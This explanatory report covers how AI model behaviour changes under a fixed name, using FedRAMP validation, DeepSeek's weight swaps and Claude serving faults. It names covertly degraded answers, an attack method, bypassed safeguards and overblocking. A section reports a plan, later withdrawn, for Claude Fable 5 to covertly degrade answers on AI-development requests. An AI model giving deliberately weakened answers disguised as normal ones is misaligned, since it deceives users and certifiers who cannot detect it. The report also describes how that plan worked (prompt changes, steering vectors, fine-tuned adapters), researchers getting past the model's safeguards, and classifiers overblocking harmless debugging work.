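FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, has to apply two federal requirements, that services use validated modules and that they install security patches. In January 2025 it adopted a policy for cases where a service can't meet both. The policy (FedRAMP, 2025) distinguishes an "update stream", which delivers the latest patches, validated or not, from a "validated module stream", which delivers only validated ones. A cloud provider must state which stream it uses by default.

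FedRAMP generally prefers update streams. If a newer version would remove a known vulnerability, the provider must install it promptly where feasible, validated or not. One reason is that keeping a module at its validated version can also prevent updates to software that depends on it, leaving flaws in the system beyond the one in the module.

Under the policy, providers must still report which module versions they use, without exception, and keep evidence that each updated major version was submitted to the validation programme within six months of its release. FedRAMP also advises them to ask their suppliers for change logs that describe any changes to the cryptographic modules.

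FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps this approach in the rules the programme launched in June 2026. Services in the strictest class, D, must use validated modules or update streams of validated modules. Those in class C should do so, and those in classes A and B may.

In October 2026, FedRAMP added that an update stream doesn't cover new algorithms, because nobody has validated them in that module. OpenSSL 3.5, for example, introduced encryption methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. A cloud provider following OpenSSL's update stream could have counted the bug fixes in 3.5 immediately, but would have had to wait for the November certificate before counting the new methods. This distinction makes sense for a library, where a repair and a new function are separate pieces of code. Updates to AI models can seldom be separated this way, since one round of training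 can correct a fault and change other behaviour as well.

### The expiry of September 2026

A validation can also lose its standing when neither the module nor the list of known attacks has changed. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that the certificates still active under the previous edition of the standard moved to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026. Vendors had plenty of warning, because the programme had been validating modules under the new edition, FIPS 140-3, since 2020, and since April 2022 NIST had accepted only changes to the old certificates that did not change their expiry dates.

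Historical status is milder than revocation, after which nobody may cite a validation as proof of compliance. NIST says historical certificates may no longer reflect current guidance. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison notes that the modules keep running, but that under NIST's definition federal agencies "should not include" them in new procurements. Allison, who works for CIQ, which sells Linux support, warns that the move to historical status could also weaken a defence contractor's position in an audit.

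The expiry affected two of OpenSSL's three certificates. Until the November certificate arrived, the only OpenSSL module with an active certificate in the project's own name was 3.1.2, the one with the unrepaired signature flaw. An agency buying a new system in October and strictly following the validation rules would have had to prefer 3.1.2 to newer versions that contained the fix.

### Whether to patch first

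NIST "strongly" recommends installing security fixes first and then getting the updated module validated quickly, though it leaves the decision to each organisation. This advice is hard to reconcile with its view that unvalidated encryption amounts to plaintext, because an agency that followed it would be protecting its data with a module that officially gives no protection until it is validated.

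Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* argues more broadly against leaving validated code unchanged. Of 415 validated modules in its data, 324 showed no public update after their first validation. People and AI tools keep finding new flaws in old code, often in the parts that read incoming data rather than in the cryptography. In a comment on the article, Peter Hesse blames the rules for making it cheaper to leave a bug alone than to fix it. The count of 324 is weaker evidence than it looks, since a module can lack updates simply because it is new or has no known flaws. But the incentive Hesse describes is real, given the validation queue.

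The case for waiting is that a patch can introduce new flaws. OpenSSL 3.0.4 fixed one vulnerability but introduced another, CVE-2022-2274, which 3.0.5 fixed. OpenSSL lists this flaw as not affecting its validated modules because 3.0.4 was not a validated version. Users who kept the validated provider and updated only the rest of the library would have avoided the new flaw in the provider. FedRAMP accepts that a validated module with a known flaw is sometimes the safer choice, for example when other measures block the attack. It also warns that validation testing may find weaknesses in a new version.

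Despite one bad release, patching first and validating afterwards still seems right for most published flaws without a good workaround. Attackers can read about a published flaw, but at first nobody knows about a flaw that a patch introduces. Cloud providers can also reduce the risk of patching. FedRAMP points out that developers can set up NIST's automated cryptographic algorithm tests to run on every release. These tests wouldn't catch every error, but they can quickly show whether the patched algorithms still give correct answers.

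Freezing a component also freezes its flaws, whether it is a statically linked library, a validated module or an AI model with fixed weights. People keep finding new attacks on fixed models, so an AI provider that replaces its models may be helping its customers. A customer who always calls the newest model is in effect on an update stream, but FedRAMP accepts update streams only from cloud providers that know which version they are running, record it and submit major updates for testing. A customer of an AI API can't do the same unless the provider announces each change.

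## DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026: one model name, changing weights

Between July and October 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek replaced the models behind its API four times. It announced each replacement, so customers could have kept track, but their programs could keep sending the same model name throughout.

Providers offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot is a name that the provider says refers to one fixed version, and it often includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version. DeepSeek treated `deepseek-v4-pro` as an alias, although the version number makes it look like a snapshot.

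### The changes by date

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) introduces V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash on 24 April, under the names `deepseek-v4-pro` and `deepseek-v4-flash`. Both were previews, but neither name included the word "preview".

On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the Flash preview with a finished version. It kept the model's architecture and size and repeated only the post-training, the later training stage that shapes how a model behaves. On 13 August it replaced the V4 Pro preview too. DeepSeek (2026) assured customers in its notice that "Model names remain unchanged", and told them in the change log to keep using `deepseek-v4-pro` to get the latest version.

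The first public sign of the August change may have been a new version number on DeepSeek's pricing page. Early on 13 August, Beijing time, a Chinese business newspaper reported that the number had become DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版API更新* (2026)). On 12 August, US time, the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the model was available through the API but had no obvious announcement page. Some customers may therefore have been using the new weights before they could read about them.

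DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September under a new name, `deepseek-flash`. It retired V4 Flash the same day and began routing requests for the old name to the new model. The finished V4 Flash had been in service for 41 days, and the change log contains no earlier warning of its retirement.

According to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), DeepSeek announced on 9 September that V4.1 Flash would answer all V4 Pro requests until V4.1 Pro was ready. On 10 September it postponed the switch to noon on 14 September, Beijing time. On 11 September it cancelled the switch, citing users' needs, and kept V4 Pro at its existing price.

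On 17 October DeepSeek put another version, V4.1-Flash-1017, behind `deepseek-flash`. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide for people who run the model with that open-source program, says the architecture, configuration and text encoding stayed the same and "only the weights change".

In mid-November DeepSeek still offered V4 Pro, and the change log listed no further release under that name. The old Flash names no longer appeared in the API reference. The table shows which model would have answered on four dates.

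| Date in 2026 | Requests to `deepseek-v4-pro` | Requests to `deepseek-v4-flash` |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | April preview | April preview |
| 14 August | V4-Pro-0813 | V4-Flash-0731 |
| 15 September | V4-Pro-0813 (V4.1 Flash under the cancelled plan) | V4.1 Flash, September weights |
| 18 October | V4-Pro-0813 | V4.1-Flash-1017, if DeepSeek was still routing the old name |

DeepSeek had done this before. Based on the releases listed in its change log, an older name, `deepseek-chat`, moved to a new model or version eleven times between May 2024 and April 2026. DeepSeek did give three months' notice before discontinuing that name.

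An assessor would have had trouble reconstructing the September events from DeepSeek's website. The change log's 10 September entry records the decision to keep V4 Pro, although DeepSeek made that decision on the 11th. In early November, the release note on the same documentation site (DeepSeek (2026)) still contained the announcement of the cancelled routing.

### How silent the changes were

DeepSeek announced the changes in release notes and, according to TechNode, also notified API users directly in September. A row in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page matched each API name to a dated version, so anyone who checked the page regularly would have seen 0813 appear.

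The API itself gave a program much less information. The sample response in DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has only `deepseek-flash` in the model field, with no date. The response also includes a "system fingerprint", which DeepSeek says represents the backend configuration. A supplier could log this value and investigate whenever it changes. But DeepSeek's description doesn't establish that new weights always produce a new fingerprint, so an unchanged fingerprint would be poor evidence that the model is the same.

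Under the cancelled plan, the customer's bill might have been the clearest sign that the model had changed. DeepSeek intended to charge the lower Flash rates for requests it rerouted, and IT之家 lists off-peak output at 4 yuan per million tokens (small pieces of text) for Flash and 13.5 yuan for V4 Pro. A hospital's accounts department could have seen that 70% drop before its engineers detected the new model.

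Suppose the hospital's supplier had chosen V4 Pro to read nurses' notes and had finished testing in July. All its test results would be for the April preview. On 14 August the dosing program, with the same code, prompts and model name as before, would have been calling V4-Pro-0813, which the supplier had not tested.

The two versions performed very differently, at least on programming. According to NVIDIA's model card, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), the preview scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and its replacement scored 62.7. DeepSeek gave the replacement an identifier equivalent to an aircraft part number, but customers had to look it up in the documentation.

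In DeepSeek's defence, the supplier had tested a preview, and people generally expect previews to change. That defence doesn't apply to V4 Flash, because a supplier who waited until 31 July for the finished version would have had it for less than six weeks.

A supplier who wanted to stay with the V4 Pro preview could not request it by name on DeepSeek's own API, but other companies still sold it. On 17 August, four days after the change, APIYI's *DeepSeek Peak-Tier Pricing Is Now Live, Plus Two BytePlus-Relayed Legacy Snapshots* (2026) still listed a version dated 25 April, which the reseller obtained through the cloud service BytePlus. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so the hospital could have run the preview on its own computers. Moving to another host only helps while that host keeps the model. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Flash* page shows that it retired the Flash preview on 30 October.

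### Why better scores don't preserve a validation

DeepSeek argued that customers would gain from the September switch. According to DeepSeek (2026), tests "by multiple parties" had put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro on performance, cost, speed and total running time. TechNode reports that these included both internal and external tests. DeepSeek's published scores mostly support the claim about performance:

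| Test | V4 Pro preview | V4-Pro-0813 | V4.1 Flash, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.7 | 42.7 | 39.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 48.2 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| CyberGym | 52.7 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 16.5 | 25.7 | 31.8 |

The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, when taken without tools such as web search. The table gives V4.1 Flash's score on the text-only questions because V4 Pro accepts only text. V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 on the full set.

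None of these tests involves reading nurses' notes, but the one on which the replacement did worse is arguably the closest to the hospital's use, because the dosing program gives the model no tools. In October V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 44.0 on the same text questions, slightly above V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had gone ahead with its plan, the hospital would have had a weaker model by this measure for about five weeks and then a stronger one, both under the name `deepseek-v4-pro`.

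A replacement that outscored V4 Pro on every test could still fail on the hospital's task. The change in average score reflects only the number of errors the new model fixes minus the number it introduces. Suppose the supplier has 1,000 old notes with known answers, and V4 Pro gets 20 of them wrong while the replacement gets 12 wrong. The replacement could have fixed eight errors and introduced none, or it could have fixed all 20 and introduced 12 in notes that V4 Pro read correctly, and the average would be the same.

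The kind of error also matters. Perhaps V4 Pro's 20 errors were all blanks, which made the program prompt the nurse for the child's weight. The replacement makes fewer errors, but if it reads 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, the program won't prompt the nurse, because the hospital's safeguard was designed for blanks. The pump then delivers 4 milligrams to a 20-kilogram child who should get 2.

To find out, the supplier has to compare the two models note by note. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. The comparison requires either a period when both models are available or a complete set of stored answers from the old one. DeepSeek's August change left no overlap on its own API, because requests using the preview's model name now went to its successor.

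Replacing the model can also change how the API treats the customer's settings. The `top_p` setting restricts the model to its likelier choices for each piece of text, and a supplier might set it low to make answers more repeatable. According to DeepSeek's November API reference, when the customer has turned off "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before answering, the API applies `top_p` for V4 Pro but ignores it for `deepseek-flash`. For Flash it always uses 1.0, which means no restriction. After a switch to Flash, the supplier's request would still have been valid, but its `top_p` setting would have had no effect.

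The format of the answers can fail in a similar way. A program can ask DeepSeek's API for JSON, a structured text format that software can easily read. If the model writes invalid JSON, the API replaces the text with spaces and may still report that the answer finished normally. If the model wrote invalid JSON more often after a change of weights, the dosing program could receive more blank replies that appear successful.

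DeepSeek's case for the switch was reasonable for most customers, who want a faster, cheaper model that does better on average. Better average performance is also a sensible reason for the hospital to test the replacement. But according to NVIDIA's model card, developers who build such models into a system need to do "additional testing using use-case-specific data", and a provider that has never seen the hospital's notes cannot do that testing for it.

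### Aliases, snapshots and notice at other providers

OpenAI gives many of its models both a short alias and a dated snapshot name. For example, a forum reply in *Clarification needed* explains that `gpt-5-mini` is an alias for `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`. Both names stop working on the same day under OpenAI's retirement schedule, so a customer gains no extra time by switching from the dated name to the short one.

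Google has also offered moving names. In September 2025 it introduced Gemini names ending in "latest" and promised two weeks' notice by email before pointing one at a new version. Two weeks is enough time to run an existing set of automated tests, but probably not to get an outside assessor's approval.

A provider that offers a snapshot normally promises to keep the weights unchanged, but not the rest of the serving stack. Anthropic's retrained biology filter showed how much can change around a fixed model. A supplier who wants to certify a product on a snapshot should therefore ask which components between request and answer the provider has agreed to keep unchanged, and get the reply in writing.

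Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In 2025 it let customers choose an upgrade rule for each deployment: upgrade when Microsoft adopts a new default version, upgrade only when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. The first rule makes the deployment an alias for Microsoft's default version. The third keeps the version fixed until Microsoft retires it, after which the deployment returns errors.

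Providers publish widely different minimum notice periods for retiring a model. The Microsoft figures come from an undated copy of Azure OpenAI's *Model retirements*, and the Anthropic figure comes from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
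| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | 60 days for generally available models, and no retirement within 365 days of launch | Fail |
| DeepSeek, September 2026 | Same day for V4 Flash; 4 days planned for V4 Pro | Go to another model |

DeepSeek's approach works better for an ordinary app, because the app keeps running. For the hospital, a failed request is usually safer than an answer from an untested model, because the program can detect the failure and ask the nurse to enter the weight by hand. If the supplier hasn't built and tested that fallback, the dosing software could stop working on a busy night, and the hospital would have good reason to prefer DeepSeek's approach.

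Some providers also put a model's retirement date in the API, where software can read it. OpenAI's list of models has an optional `shutdown_date` field that a customer's program can check daily. In December 2025, DeepSeek went further and offered an experimental model at a web address that contained the expiry date, so every customer had to copy the date into their own code.

These notice periods are weaker than contractual guarantees. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although its policy is six months for generally available models. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on its retirement page.

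Providers can change the policies too. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* guaranteed that a model would stay available for at least a year after launch and generally promised six months' notice before retirement. The notice period is now 60 days, so a manufacturer who had built a product around the older terms would have lost about four months of preparation time. Anthropic also warns that retirement dates may differ for customers who reach its models through a cloud platform.

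Even the recommended replacement can change during the notice period. When OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement in June 2026, it recommended GPT-5.5, according to the table quoted in *Clarification needed*. A later edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November the recommendation was GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer could stay with GPT-5.5, but one who wanted the next validation to remain useful for as long as possible might have started it three times.

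### Model lifetimes and product lifetimes

OpenAI's retirement dates also show how long a snapshot lasts. Each lifetime here starts on the date in the snapshot's name, which is close to its release, and ends at its shutdown.

| Snapshot | Shutdown | Approximate lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` (June 2023) | 23 October 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
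| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| `o3-2025-04-16` | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |

Certified products last much longer than these models. Hospitals often keep an infusion pump for around ten years, and airliners commonly fly for 20 to 30. A ten-year pump would outlast three successive models with the lifespan of `gpt-4-0613`, or seven with the lifespan of GPT-5. For an aircraft in service for 25 years, the figures would be seven and 18.

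The notice periods are short even for a single replacement. If validating an AI product took as long as validating a simple cryptographic module, 60 days' notice might be too short for the testing, and six months' notice would be too short for the approval. The manufacturer would have to start validating the next model well before the provider announced that it was retiring the current one.

Providers retire models because keeping them available is expensive. Anthropic's *Deprecation commitments* says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, but a hospital can't use a preserved model if it can't send it requests.

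A manufacturer may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI says that some developers can arrange dedicated capacity for this, but it publishes no price or maximum term and directs customers to its sales team. A pump manufacturer that needs one model for ten years would do well to discuss terms before it applies for certification, while it can still choose another supplier.

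## Claude, 2025 and 2026: changed behaviour under the same model name

A contract that keeps a model available for ten years doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way throughout, because the provider still controls the serving stack around it. Anthropic's publications about its own systems show how much can change behind a Claude model name without retraining the model.

### Three faults in August 2025

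In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate faults in its serving stack, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It aims for the same quality on all three, but each needs its own code.

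The earliest fault was in the routing. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of its Sonnet 4 model with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). From 5 August, the router mistakenly sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work across its machines increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

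The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud were much less exposed, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of requests, and on Google's cloud the share stayed below 0.0004%.

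If the hospital's supplier had sent 50 test notes to Sonnet 4 every night, the chance of at least one reaching a wrong server on a given night would have been only about one in three. This assumes a misrouting rate of 0.8% and ignores the stickiness. The model might still have read a misrouted note correctly.

The second fault began on 25 August, when a configuration error on the TPU servers made the software occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A program can easily detect Thai characters in an English answer, but not a wrong digit in a child's weight, because it looks like any other digit.

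The third fault was a compiler bug that affected how each token is chosen. Before drawing a token, the sampling code keeps only the most likely ones, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Finding them means sorting a long list spread over tens of chips. To save time, Anthropic used a faster routine called approximate top-k, which could make mistakes near the bottom of the list, where they hardly matter. The bug, in Google's compiler for TPUs, sometimes made the routine drop the most likely token.

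In the hospital, a nurse might write "44 lb (20 kg)". Asked for the weight in kilograms, the model gives "20" a probability of 98% and "44" a probability of 1.5%, with the remaining 0.5% shared among other tokens. If the sampling code drops "20", it will choose "44" about three times out of four, and the pump will then deliver 4 milligrams instead of 2. The model's weights have produced the right probabilities, and a checksum of them would match.

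The bug had been in the compiler for some time. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later attributed the problem to rounding. The model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits, so two steps could produce different results for which token was most likely. In a simplified example, one step finds a top probability of 0.7 and sets a cutoff there. Another step uses the 16-bit version of that number, 0.6992, and discards the token because it is below the cutoff.

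On 26 August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove this mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed, but it had been masking the bug in approximate top-k. This is a hard case for change impact analysis, because an engineer reviewing the rewrite would have been looking at the new code, and the harm came from a compiler that nobody had changed.

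Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It published the share of traffic affected only for the routing fault. The compiler bug would have been hard to measure anyway, because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, whether debugging tools were switched on, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. The hospital's request might therefore fail once and succeed a moment later with the same note, depending on how busy the server was.

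Anthropic repaired the fault by switching to exact top-k and doing more of the arithmetic in 32 bits. It warned that the correction could slightly change which tokens were kept near the threshold, and that some users might want to adjust their `top_p` setting. A careful supplier would therefore have had reason to retest after the repair as well as after the fault.

### Why Anthropic was slow to find them

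Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most conversations. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

On 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began, Anthropic used its incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), to publish dates for two of the faults and thank users for the reports that had helped isolate them. By then the hospital could have learned that it had been at risk, but it couldn't have used the published dates and percentages to work out which of its own answers to recheck.

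Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A test that compared the fast routine with a full sort at many batch sizes might well have caught the compiler bug, though it might also have missed it because the bug depended so much on the surrounding operations.

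Faults of this kind are common in software that runs language models. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reported issues in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, where the output was wrong but no error message appeared. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes several more TPU compiler faults that a group of AI agents found and fixed. One of these faults also affected top-k, returning the wrong positions for the largest values in a narrow table. A hospital that ran a model on its own machines could have such bugs too, though it could decide when to install a new version of the serving software.

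### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Users complained again the following spring, this time about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic blamed three changes to the product.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Quicker but somewhat weaker work |
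| Older reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated the deletion | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so in this case the company knew about the loss and accepted it when it made medium the default. A message in the product explained the change. Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most left the setting alone even after Anthropic made it more prominent. Anthropic later reversed the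 decision and set the default to high for most models and to a still higher level for the new Opus 4.7.

The second change was meant to save money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic temporarily stores recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper to process. After an idle hour the cache would already have expired, so Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then carry on as before. Because of the bug, it deleted earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step was lost.

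The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product. It arose only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. Once the investigation began, they took more than a week to find the cause. The bug also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The bill may therefore have been an early sign of the change, as with DeepSeek's cancelled switch.

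Anthropic introduced the length limit because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The added line set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss. The engineers ran a broader set of evaluations only after complaints, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed the 3% drop. The drop appeared with Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7, so a developer who had stayed with the older model to avoid surprises still got worse results from an instruction written for the newer one.

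Anthropic said the API was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights were also unaffected. A hospital program that called the API directly would not have been affected. But the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that developers use to build their own agents, so a supplier who had built the dosing program with that kit could have been affected. In at least two of the three cases, Claude Code had changed the requests it sent to the API. It first sent a lower effort setting, and later an instruction to discard old reasoning.

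Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and plans to release riskier changes gradually. Gradual release is a sensible way to catch mistakes early, but its drawback for a certifier is that two customers may be using different versions of the product on the same day.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's testing and safeguards, describes them as two configurations of the same model. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5, which used classifiers to detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Certifying the weights would therefore have meant certifying two products that behave very differently on some questions.

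In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. It promised the same for suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. The system card included one more safeguard that the announcement did not list.

Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which concerned requests to help develop frontier AI models, for example by designing the chips or the training systems for them. For these requests Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". The system card named three methods:

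- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's intermediate results, pushing its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that a server can switch on when it wants them.

The response would still have carried the name Fable 5, and an integrity check on the main weights file could have passed as well.

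Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations, the affected share could be large. If they each sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limits would have applied to at least 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably send far more than the average customer, which would make the true share lower.

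Anthropic said it set the limits because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It said it hid them because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, and that takes time. It thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its replies to serve its maker's goals. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile" in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that the policy defeated its own purpose because Anthropic would still use its best model for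 frontier research, which would keep advancing the frontier and give the company power over everyone else. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic, accepting in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such work, but he called the hidden method a serious mistake.

The objection to secrecy is stronger for certification. A program can detect a refusal, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary one. Tests on other subjects can't reveal the limit because it doesn't apply to them. The limit never targeted nurses' notes, but a hospital would have had to trust the provider about that.

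Anthropic quickly backed down, apologising by 10 June for making "the wrong tradeoff" and issuing a revised system card on 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did for biology and cybersecurity, and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

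The revised card's changelog records that the safeguard changed, but the section on safeguards no longer includes the original description. Its wording can still be found in quotations, such as Willison's and the one in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A supplier who relies on a provider's documentation should therefore keep a dated copy with the test results.

### Fable 5 after its return in July

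On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. A hospital that depended on Fable 5 would have been without it for 19 days, and Anthropic's policy of giving 60 days' notice before retiring a model would not have helped.

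The relaunched Fable 5 had a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Mercor, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, measured the relaunched model and published the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*:

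| Mercor's test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, software engineering | about 65% | 54.8% |
| APEX-SWE: integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE: finding faults from a running system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier. Mercor's scores alone can't prove this, but almost all of the loss was in debugging, where Anthropic had said false alarms would increase, and the professional-services score hardly changed. A supplier who tested only one kind of task could have concluded, depending on the task, that nothing had happened or that the model had become much worse.

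A later pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, also share their weights and allow a more direct comparison. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computing tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap alone is only borderline evidence of a difference. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, though paddo points out that the benchmark's subjects don't include cybersecurity.

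### Averages and fallback models

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That average is of little use to the supplier of a specialised product. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused almost every biology and cybersecurity question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. An assessor would have to check whether the supplier has switched on this fallback to know which score describes the product.

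If a second model answers some requests, the certificate must cover that model too. Safety results for the first may not carry over, as some of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 show. paddo describes one in which attackers tried to manipulate the model and the safeguards diverted 64% of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks involved fallback answers, and none involved the 2,826 answers that came from Fable 5.1 itself.

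The fallback model can also change. The system card describes it as the most recent Claude Opus model, which effectively makes it an alias. In June that was Opus 4.8, and by 7 August Anthropic was sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5. A supplier who tested both Fable 5 and its fallback in July could have been using an untested fallback a month later.

### Which changes a customer could detect or refuse

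The episodes include faults, which Anthropic didn't intend, decisions about how a product should work, and safeguards against misuse.

| Change | Kind | Could a customer detect it? | Could a customer refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | Fault | Only by repeated testing | No, except by moving to another provider's cloud |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | Fault | Sometimes, from stray characters | As above |
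| Compiler error, 2025 | Fault | Only by repeated testing | As above |
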